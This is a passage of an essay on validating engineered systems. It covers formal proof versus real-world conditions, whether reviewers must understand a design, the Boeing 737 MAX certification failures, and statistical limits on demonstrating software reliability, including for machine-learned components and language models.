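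This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Fetzer showed that proof is useless, but it doesn't answer his main point and concedes most of it. The remaining question is how often the model and the physical thing differ in practice. Jackson usefully contrasts the computer with its surroundings. Manufacturers have worked hard to make computers behave as their manuals describe, so programmers can usually treat them as formal systems, but nobody has done the same for runways. Fetzer's gap between the abstract machine and the physical one is therefore real but usually small, while Smith's gap between the model and the world can be very large.

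In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson also sees good reason to believe that most software-related failures have causes other than a program's failure to satisfy a formal specification. If he is right, the larger risk lies in D and R. The risk that a program doesn't satisfy its specification is still not negligible, and people have found errors even in formally verified software.

### Formalising D and R

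An obvious answer to Smith is to include more of the world in the proof. Engineers can also write D and R in logic and have a computer check that R follows. This is worth doing, and the reverse-thrust example can show what happens when someone tries it.

Suppose an engineer replaces D2 with a more careful statement: the wheels reach 72 knots within a second of landing if the water is less than 3 mm deep, the tyre tread is at least 2 mm deep and each main gear carries at least 6,300 kg. (Apart from the load, these figures are illustrative, and this isn't a real rule about aquaplaning.) R no longer follows for every landing, and the computer will report this. The engineer now knows that the design needs another way to detect landings that don't meet these conditions, or a rule against making them.

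But someone has to find out whether the water is less than 3 mm deep. At Warsaw the weather station measured 2 mm of rain, while the commission thought 3 to 4 mm might have fallen on the runway. It described the water there as an uneven layer whose thickness was hard to define. The engineer could write equations for rainfall, slope and drainage, but someone would then have to check that the equations fit this runway and that a gauge at the weather station is a good guide to rain elsewhere. Adding more equations would not remove the need to check them against physical conditions.

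Jackson explains why this last step is always necessary. Each basic term in a formal description needs what he calls a designation, an ordinary-language rule for recognising the thing it refers to. For example, if the rule for the formula Mother(x, y) is "x is the mother of y", readers won't know whether to count stepmothers. "x is the genetic mother of y" is better, though he can imagine genetic engineering that would make even this unclear. A rule can't be perfect, but it has to be good enough for the world where people will use the system. Conclusions drawn from the formulas can be no more accurate than the match between the terms and the world.

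During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, operators needed a light that showed whether a certain valve was shut. The light instead showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and it indicated "shut" while the valve was open. Suppose someone had written the requirement as a formula, with the term ValveShut, but had taken that term to refer to the current. They could have proved that the light met the requirement, but it would still have indicated "shut" while the valve was open.

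Formalising D still makes the remaining question easier to answer. "Do the wheels always turn on landing?" is vague, and a busy engineer may never think to ask it, but someone can answer "How deep is the water?" by measuring it on the runway with a ruler. Jackson recommends choosing basic terms that people can recognise as reliably as possible, and engineers can sensibly stop formalising when they reach those terms.

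R is harder to settle this way, because it can be stated precisely and still be the wrong requirement. In the example, R makes reverse thrust available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway, which looks unobjectionable. But the Lufthansa aircraft rolled off the end of the runway at 72 knots, and under R as written, its reversers should have shut off there, 90 metres before the embankment. They stayed on until the impact, which is surely what the pilots would have wanted. Changing "runway" to "ground" would fix this case, but someone would have had to imagine the overrun or ask a pilot to discover that the word needed changing, because no proof from D and S would have shown it.

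## Does validation require understanding the design?

A pilot could have told the engineers that "runway" was the wrong word without knowing how a thrust reverser works. So people can apparently validate at least some things about a design they don't understand. Still, there is a tempting argument that validating a product does require such understanding:

1. To validate a product is to judge whether it is fit for its intended use.
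2. Nobody ever writes down that use in full.
3. So people have to compare the product with what they want, including things they find out they want only when they use it.
4. People can't make this comparison without understanding the design.
5. Therefore, validation requires people to understand the design.

The first three premises are roughly right for complex products. Whether the fourth is true depends on what "understanding the design" means, but it is false on the most natural reading.

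### The first three premises

The first premise matches what ISO and NASA mean by validating a product. It doesn't cover the validation of requirements, which engineers can do before there is any design to understand.

Judging fitness also involves predicting. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance for makers of medical devices, defines validation partly as confirming that requirements "can be consistently fulfilled". That has to include future patients. Someone validating an infusion pump must therefore decide both whether nurses want what the pump did in the trial and whether it will keep doing it in conditions the trial didn't cover.

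The second premise is too strong for simple products, since a buyer could probably describe everything that matters about a steel washer on one page. It is much more plausible for an airliner. Christopher Hart chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities that examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. In his letter introducing JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), he warned that written rules become less likely to cover every scenario as systems become more complex, so an aircraft that complies with all of them isn't necessarily safe. Firms should still write down what they can, and the FDA holds that nobody can complete software validation without a written requirements specification.

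The third premise mostly follows from the second. If the document is incomplete, the missing part has to come from the people whose wants it should have recorded. But those people don't have to make the comparison themselves. A patient on an infusion pump may be unconscious, and passengers don't fly the aircraft, so nurses and pilots judge partly on their behalf.

### Four kinds of understanding

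People can understand several different things about the infusion pump. (The bent elbow is a new invented detail.)

| Understanding of | What someone who has it knows |
|---|---|
| The need | Nurses want to hear about a blockage before it harms the patient, and don't want to run to a bed for nothing |
| Behaviour | After a blockage, the alarm takes 18 seconds at 100 mL an hour and half an hour at 1 mL an hour |
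| Mechanism | The pump senses pressure, and the tube stretches, so the pressure rises gradually |
| Rationale | The engineers set the pressure limit high enough to keep the alarm quiet when a patient bends an elbow |

A nurse who judges the pump has to understand the need, or she has nothing to compare the pump with. But this is knowledge of wards and patients, so it doesn't support a premise about the design. She also has to know how the pump behaves in the conditions that matter, including slow infusions, so Premise 4 is true if "understanding the design" means knowing what the product does.

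Most people would take the phrase to mean knowing how the design works, and perhaps why somebody made it that way. The nurse can make her comparison without knowing either. If she learns that the alarm takes half an hour, she can tell that this is too long, whether the cause is a stretchy tube or a slow processor. On this reading, premise 4 is false and the argument fails.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) makes a similar point about technology in general. It argues that what counts as adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. In its example, a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without having the same knowledge.

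However, somebody still has to find out how the pump behaves. They can run it at 1 mL an hour, block the tube and wait, or they can calculate the delay from how far the tube stretches, as the team did. Knowledge of the mechanism is thus one source of evidence about behaviour, and it is especially useful for untested conditions. Its importance for validation depends on how well other evidence can replace it.

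### A medicine with an unknown mechanism

In medicine, other evidence has often taken the place of understanding how a treatment works. The FDA approved levetiracetam, a drug for epilepsy, in 1999. Doctors in the trials added either the drug or a placebo to the medicines their patients already took and counted seizures. In one trial, seizures fell by at least half in about four in ten patients on the higher dose, compared with about one in ten on the placebo. Theory would have been a poor guide, since the drug had done badly in the standard animal tests for epilepsy medicines. The American label described the drug's precise mechanism as unknown, and continued to do so after researchers identified a protein in nerve cells that it binds to in 2004.

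The regulators understood that patients needed fewer seizures without intolerable side effects. They also had good evidence about how the drug behaved. For example, doctors knew that the kidneys remove most of the drug, so patients with weak kidneys need a lower dose. Researchers can learn this by measuring the drug in blood and urine, without knowing why it prevents seizures.

This is a clear counterexample to premise 4 if the premise is about mechanism. But medicines are a favourable case because the molecule stays the same after approval, hundreds of patients can take part in a trial, and doctors continue to report problems afterwards. Even so, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 would not appear in about nine out of ten trials with 1,000 patients.

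The FDA is more demanding about software. In its guidance, it warns that testing alone is usually not enough to show that software is fit for its intended use, and recommends combining testing with other methods, such as inspecting the code. The difference is partly justified because engineers can read a program, while nobody can look up why a molecule calms a nerve cell. If a firm can learn how its product works with reasonable effort, it has little excuse for ignoring that knowledge.

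### Users and test pilots

Users often judge products without knowing what is inside them, and sometimes their ignorance is useful. A firm needs to find out, among other things, whether a nurse who has never seen the circuit diagram can respond to an alarm, and the engineer who designed the alarm is a poor judge of that.

Test pilots can be misleading substitutes for ordinary users because they know much more. JATR noted that a test pilot knows in advance which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight isn't expecting any fault. In its guidance, the FAA tries to correct for this by telling test pilots to wait before they respond. The pilots often allow one second to recognise the fault and three more to react.

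JATR found no studies that supported these figures. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event. FAA studies of general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft, found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes.

A test pilot can judge how an aircraft handles but can't easily react as a surprised pilot would, and knowing more about the design wouldn't help. But someone has to decide which faults the pilots should face, and on the 737 MAX that decision was badly wrong.

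### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737. Its engineers found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Partly to counter this, they added MCAS, a function in the flight control computer that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor's reading of the angle exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

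Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. Hart's letter describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two flights with faulty sensor readings. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 59 degrees higher than the right, and 157 people died. FAA (2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and its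 authority over the stabiliser.

Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake and rated it "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement easily, override it without exceptional skill or strength, re-trim the aircraft immediately and follow a memorised procedure. According to JATR, MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in the four seconds allowed for a response the stabiliser would move slightly more than one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. On the Lion Air flight, the first automatic movement lasted 10 seconds, which at the same rate is 2.7 degrees.

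Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop. According to the NTSB, Boeing wanted to see how they responded to the movement regardless of its cause. But the simulation left out other effects that the cause had on the accident flights. The false reading that triggered MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and brought up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

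A different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, and eventually switched off the electric trim and continued with manual trim. The NTSB found that all three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that these crews faced several alarms and alerts at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

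The pilots in the simulator didn't need to know how MCAS worked. If Boeing had fed a false sensor reading into a faithful simulator, they would have met the alarms and the stabilizer movement together, and their responses would have been informative. This black-box test would have been enough to show the problem. But knowledge of the design mattered for choosing the test, because the person most likely to think of it was someone who knew that one sensor affected MCAS, the column shaker and the instrument readings.

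The same goes for knowing whether the simulator was faithful. JATR noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce the forces on the manual trim wheel, which pilots have to turn once they switch off the electric trim. A pilot who had tried this only in the simulator would have misjudged how hard the wheel was to turn.

Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS was connected to, but JATR found that the FAA, though "not completely unaware" of MCAS, had received information about it in fragments, through disconnected groups. Boeing hadn't updated the certification plans to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. The certification review also focused on the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but they fell outside the review because they had not changed and MCAS didn't affect them.

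JATR believes that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser. It thinks the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column to raise or lower the nose. JATR was judging something that never happened, though it had seen much of the paperwork. Better-informed reviewers might still have accepted the assumption that pilots react in four seconds, because the FAA's own guidance encouraged it and they wouldn't have learned how surprised people behave by studying MCAS.

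The case supports a weaker version of premise 4. The people who judge a product must understand the need it is meant to meet and see enough of the product's behaviour. Whoever decides what to show them often has to understand the mechanism too, or they might leave out the conditions that matter.

### Shared understanding

No single person understands a whole airliner, so if validation required such a person, no airliner could be validated. Yet Hart's letter reports a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Understanding spread over many people must therefore usually be enough, at least when they can draw on a lot of experience with earlier aircraft.

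It is harder to say when a group understands something that none of its members does. Zhu and colleagues propose a practical definition, in which the members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can keep this ability going as people leave or new evidence arrives. A shared folder of correct documents isn't enough, because somebody has to be able to connect the right ones.

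By this standard, the organisations behind the MAX had the first ingredient but were weak on the others. JATR found the description of MCAS scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that granted approvals on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's procedures required engineers in that unit to try to resolve difficulties internally before involving the FAA's experts. JATR also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers. Some documents were out of date and described an earlier version of MCAS.

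The members of a group like this could together know every fact needed to foresee the accidents and still not foresee them. JATR's remedies are mostly meant to connect such facts. It recommends that the FAA refuse descriptions scattered across several documents, and that mandatory reviews cover the whole aircraft, including the crew. Somebody at such a review needs to know which parts affect which others, but doesn't need to know every part in detail. For MCAS, knowing that the sensor affected both the stabiliser and the alarms might have been enough to prompt the missing trial.

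Zhu and colleagues suggest testing shared understanding before a group takes over responsibility. The new group has to find and combine the relevant expertise, explain the limits of what it is taking on, and identify questions that remain open. The test sounds sensible, but they haven't tried it with a real team, and they warn that a group might repeat the right words with little understanding.

### Changes after release

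A product may change after it passes validation. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change to the software after its initial production and distribution.

One explanation is that the people who changed the software didn't know why it was written that way. The FDA notes that software staff change jobs often, so those who maintain a program may not have helped develop it. It also warns that a small change in one place can cause serious problems elsewhere.

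The infusion pump shows how this might happen. Suppose a new programmer wants to shorten the half-hour delay on slow infusions, and lowers the pressure limit so that 0.1 mL of extra drug sets off the alarm instead of 0.5 mL. The delay at 1 mL an hour falls from 30 minutes to 6, and the pump still passes every old test of the delay. But now the alarm also sounds whenever a patient bends an elbow, and after a week the nurses stop hurrying to respond. The programmer understood the mechanism but didn't know the reason for the old limit.

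This makes the value of rationale plausible, but the recall figures don't measure it. The FDA doesn't say how many of the 192 changes came from people who lacked the original reasons, and developers can also break their own programs while remembering why they wrote them that way. It also doesn't give the total number of changes, so these figures can't be used to tell how risky a typical change was. Firms may change software many times while it is on sale, and this alone would produce a good number of faulty changes. Measuring the value of rationale would require comparing similar changes by programmers with and without access to the original reasons.

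A firm can also preserve some of the benefit when no one remembers the rationale. If the original engineers had saved a test with a bent elbow, the new programmer would have seen it fail. The FDA recommends this kind of retesting, called regression testing, for parts of the program that a change might have affected. But a saved test protects only against the problem it covers, while someone who knows the rationale may notice related problems, such as a patient rolling onto the tube.

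The FDA also wants firms to work out how far each change affects the whole program and to test accordingly, which takes some knowledge of how the parts fit together. Without it, a firm has to assume that any change could affect anything. Drug makers are close to this position. If a chemist alters the active molecule even slightly, the firm usually has a new drug and needs new trials. Levetiracetam's makers could manage without knowing its mechanism partly because they weren't planning to change the molecule. A company that updates its product every month would find it very expensive to validate the whole product again each time.

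### Whether the judge must be human

The third premise assumes that people do the comparing. Information about what people want has to come from them, but software might be able to do the comparison. A firm could simulate nurses responding to its alarm, or ask an AI system to review the design and predict what real nurses would dislike.

The four-second pilot was itself a very simple simulated user. Engineers used it instead of real people to decide whether pilots could manage a fault. It failed because nobody had checked it against ordinary pilots facing several alarms. A more elaborate simulation could fail in the same way, so a firm would have to validate it against real users, like any other model.

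If the match is good, the simulation could replace many human trials. Drug regulators similarly accept a drop in blood pressure in place of a measured drop in strokes, because earlier trials in patients established the connection. But they would have no such evidence for a new measurement, and a firm would have none for a simulated nurse in a kind of ward that nobody had studied. People's wants also change as they use things. The makers of the portable device learned about the Coast Guard only after they had begun, and simulated versions of the original users would have gone on approving the original device. A firm therefore still needs some contact with real users, though an occasional sample could be enough.

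An AI reviewer might be particularly useful against the fragmentation JATR found, since it could read every document about an aircraft and look for connections between them. On the MAX, though, some of the documents it relied on would have been out of date. The FDA advises firms to use independent reviewers with "sufficient knowledge" to evaluate the project, and the same advice should apply to AI reviewers. If one AI system both designs the pump and predicts what nurses want from it, a single wrong assumption about nurses could spoil both the design and the review.

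So premise 3 needs a small correction. People have to supply the standard, and somebody has to check any substitute judge against people's own judgments, but a human doesn't have to make every comparison. There may be exceptions where part of what people want is to decide for themselves. For example, a town hasn't let its residents choose between two plans if it only simulates their votes.

### Understanding that checking doesn't need

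Zhu and colleagues argue that even if AI systems could produce and check designs so reliably that a human reviewer added nothing, people would still have reasons to understand the results. They assume this reliability for the sake of argument and don't test whether any system has it.

The paper gives four reasons for people to understand the alternatives. Those who do can better decide what to aim for. They can act more effectively, for instance when they repair a fault or recognise that a product has reached its limits. They can take part in shared decisions and hold others to account. They may also want to know for its own sake, as someone might study a proof out of curiosity. Only the second reason depends on improving the product or using it correctly. The paper adds that an AI system's explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood it, so engineers should plan for human understanding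 from the start.

One of their two hypothetical cases concerns an energy storage material. Automated tests have already shown that it performs acceptably within a certain range, and further human checking wouldn't improve the decision to use it. Two explanations of how the material degrades fit the records equally well. The scientists want to know which is right, so they design an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, while the material stays in use. Validating the material doesn't require this experiment, but the scientists learn something from it.

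In the other case, a community compares plans for local energy. The forecasts are adequate, and at first most participants want as much energy as possible. After exploring the consequences, they may decide that preserving land matters more. Understanding then affects validation indirectly, by changing the need but not the forecasts, so a plan that would have met the original need may not meet the new one. The participants have to understand what each plan would do to the land and the energy supply, but not how the forecasting model works.

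Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that both cases are thought experiments they judged themselves, so the cases don't show that people would learn much or decide better in practice. Their argument also doesn't require anyone to understand every product. They accept that learning takes time and money, and that people may reasonably delegate. A hospital that only wants a reliable pump could agree with all four reasons and still spend its training budget on something else.

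## What testing can show about a design nobody understands

A hospital that only wants a reliable pump could ask the maker to run it many times and count the failures. Such black-box tests require no knowledge of how the pump works, and they can provide strong evidence that it meets a modest reliability target. Testing flight controls this way against the targets regulators set would take hundreds of thousands of years.

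### Tests without a failure

Say the pump has to respond to a series of demands, such as blocked tubes, and fails on each with the same probability p. If the demands are independent, the probability that it handles n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose α, the largest chance they will accept of passing a pump that fails this often. They then run enough tests to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to α:

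n = ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln α / p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln α is almost exactly 3. The 59 trials with nurses came from this formula, with p = 0.05. For a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the firm needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 46,000 at 99% confidence (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). At one test a minute, 30,000 tests take three weeks. If the plan allows one failure, the firm needs about 47,000 tests at 95% confidence. If engineers repair the fault that caused a failure, they have a new product and must start counting tests again.

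Automation makes it practical to test against stricter targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test rig at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, one core needs four hours to run the 4.61 million tests that support a claimed failure rate of at most one in a million at 99% confidence. The rig spent most of its time checking the answers. Without that step, it could run about a million cases a second.

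Other products work continuously, so their makers count hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), and setting this equal to α gives:

T = −ln α / λ

The usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) repeat one explanation of this figure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, then the rate of each failure must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

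With λ = 10⁻⁹ and 95% confidence, T is about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Ten thousand units running at once would need 34 years. The whole fleet would fly about 1/300 of those hours before it retired.

### What the formula assumes

These numbers hold only if the tests match the operational profile, which is the range of conditions the product meets in use and how often each occurs. A pump's blockage alarm might never fail during fast infusions but miss one blockage in 100 during slow ones. If one test in 1,000 uses a slow infusion, the overall failure rate in testing is one in 100,000, and the pump has a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. In a ward for newborns, where nearly every infusion is slow, the same alarm would miss about one blockage in 100.

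Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two profiles be identical, not just similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination is a single 32-bit number, 30,000 random tests have about one chance in 140,000 of finding it. But if a customer's other equipment happens to send that number every few weeks, the software will enter maintenance mode each time.

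The tests must also be independent. If the 30,000 tests come in 300 batches of 100, and each batch passes or fails as a whole, the firm has only 300 independent results, which support a claim of one failure in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

Finally, somebody or something has to recognise every failure. Ashmore's calculation doesn't cover incorrect requirements, because his rig checks each answer against a specification. A rig that checked the Airbus braking logic against its specification would presumably have recorded the landing at Warsaw as a success.

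### Butler and Finelli on aircraft software

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, used this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that nobody can measure the reliability of the most critical software. They took a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ an hour. A system that just meets it fails once in about ten billion hours, so testers would wait on average 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. To reliably distinguish this system from one ten times worse, they would have to see three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 units.

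Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. In the first, engineers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Real products also contain faults that rarely cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes fault counts from reliability using a study of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years.

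The second shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of a program from one specification and use the majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. The vote can be wrong only if at least two versions are wrong on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A few weeks of testing would then seem enough for the firm to show an extremely low failure rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻².

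Teams that work separately can still make related mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but these two fail together on one in 10,000 because both fail only on hard inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson looked for this effect by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. They found far more joint failures than independence predicts and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

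Their versions failed often enough for joint failures to appear in testing. With more reliable versions, testing may miss them. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures. A firm that then assumed the versions failed independently would claim a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher.

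Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day in use, and testers can feed it ten a second, the expected wait for the first failure drops to 1.3 years. Flight controls already handle ten or more inputs a second in use, so testing them at that rate doesn't shorten the wait.

### Even odds

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a prior (how likely they think each possibility is before seeing evidence) and revise it as results come in.

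Someone who knows nothing about a program might treat every failure rate λ as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt), so high rates have become less credible. Averaging over all the rates, the probability that the program survives another s hours is:

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of failing in a ten-hour flight is 10/1,010, or about 1%. For that chance to be one in a billion, the program would first have to run without failure for about ten billion hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure.

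The even odds depend on the prior used to represent knowing nothing. Another standard prior, which favours low rates, gives 71%. The program would still need about five billion hours under that prior, so the practical conclusion hardly changes.

### Knowledge of the design as a prior

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and taking that knowledge into account can greatly reduce the testing they need. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a program has no faults, and expects a faulty version to fail once in 1,000 demands. The program then passes 3,000 tests. A faulty program would have only a 5% chance of passing them all, so the reviewer's probability of a fault drops from 10% to about 0.5%, and the probability of failure on the next demand becomes about one in 180,000. Someone who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would get only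 about one in 3,000 from the same tests. If the reviewer's 90% confidence was justified but the estimate of how often a faulty program fails was wrong, the probability of failure on the next demand would still be at most about one in 76,000.

The tests didn't supply the 90%, though. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it could rest on a formal proof and high confidence that the specification captures what matters for safety. That confidence requires somebody to understand the need and the environment. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* covers another possible basis, the record of earlier products. Using that record requires less understanding of the new design, but someone must be able to explain why the old products resemble it. If a firm's usual team designed ten good pumps and an unfamiliar method produced the eleventh, the record of the first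 ten may be very weak evidence that the eleventh is good.

Some of the knowledge can come from a tool that examines the program. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random tests with symbolic analysis, which works out what a program does for whole groups of inputs at once. If such an analysis proved that a program was correct for 99% of the inputs it meets in use, testers would need about 300 failure-free tests on the other 1%, instead of 30,000 across all inputs, to support a claim that the program fails at most once in 10,000 uses. No person needs to understand how the program works, but the tool needs access to the program's internal workings and a definition of failure.

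### Service history

A product that has run for years may have accumulated more operating hours than any laboratory could provide. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes guidance on using such experience, and firms call a product with a suitable record "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run critical software on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than three times what the formula requires for a target of one failure in ten million hours.

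They think the claim would probably fail anyway. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since it started, including the order and timing. Each run from start to shutdown is then one enormous input, and hardly any input appears in the log twice. They can't see how anyone could show that future use will have the same profile. In Linux, some memory isn't even reset at the start, because the system uses its leftover contents to generate random numbers.

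This standard seems too strict, because taken literally it would rule out almost every service history. A kernel that has run for 100 million hours surely deserves more trust than one written last week. But to calculate an exact failure rate, engineers need a reason to treat different inputs as equivalent, and that reason usually comes from knowing how the software works. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a program that detects a rapid rise in temperature. An engineer who knows that it uses only a short series of recent readings can count each series as a separate demand and ignore earlier readings.

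Without such knowledge, people may not know what all the inputs are. The developers of one application assured its assessors that it didn't depend on satellite navigation signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. This black-box test required no access to the code. But somebody had to think of using a jammer, because a million hours of operation with good reception wouldn't have shown the problem.

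An operating history also covers only a particular version of a product, and a new product has none. The first users of a critical product therefore have to rely on some other argument.

### A simple, well-understood backup

Littlewood and Rushby offer the most useful answer for a complicated design. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim they contain no mistakes, so its probability of failure only had to be one in 1,000 demands or lower. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

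Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Instead of estimating how often B fails, the assessors estimate the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would fail. They then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The whole system can fail only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect, so:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

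Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying doesn't apply here. They objected because two versions may both fail on the same hard demand, but whether B contains a fault doesn't depend on the demand. If the assessors know the two probabilities, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability they should give to A failing on a given demand.

In practice they don't know the probabilities. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, take up the difficulty that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still be linked. For example, if A fails a test because somebody misread the requirements, the assessor has reason to worry about B too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term, C, for causes that could defeat both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A's failure and 10⁻² for B's imperfection,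 which gives:

10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵

The engineers don't have to understand how A works, because they can support its 10⁻³ figure with about 3,000 failure-free tests if the tests meet the assumptions above. They do have to understand B thoroughly. Half of the total risk comes from C, which work on either channel alone won't reduce. To keep C small, people have to know what dangers the system must prevent and which sensors, assumptions and connections the channels share.

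On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, such a connection disabled a backup. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers was producing correct commands but could no longer send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

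False alarms are a drawback of a backup, since B can shut down a reactor that was working properly. The method works best when the system has a safe state to go to. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and some patients would be in danger if their pump stopped. In those cases the backup has to hand control to another working system.

### Machine-learned components

Engineers now apply the same statistics to machine-learned components, whose workings people often understand only in outline. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assigns such a component a failure probability, so that safety engineers can combine it with the failure rates of ordinary parts. That probability stays constant only while the mix of inputs does. For example, a detector that fails mostly in fog will fail more often in autumn, when fog is more common, even if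 nobody has changed the detector. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) adds that acceptance on statistical grounds requires a fixed configuration, which is difficult for a supplier that updates its model every few weeks.

Zhao argues that a language model has no single reliability, because each user brings a different operational profile. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the first kind, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 59% would be.

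Zhao also points out that black-box testing is harder when nobody understands the mechanism. A programmer can see that a calculator discards spaces, so testing "17+25" also covers "17 + 25". Nobody can assume that a language model will treat two formats of the same prompt alike. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive to format, but a tester would have to measure that. A fair test therefore has to sample both the questions people ask and the ways they phrase them.

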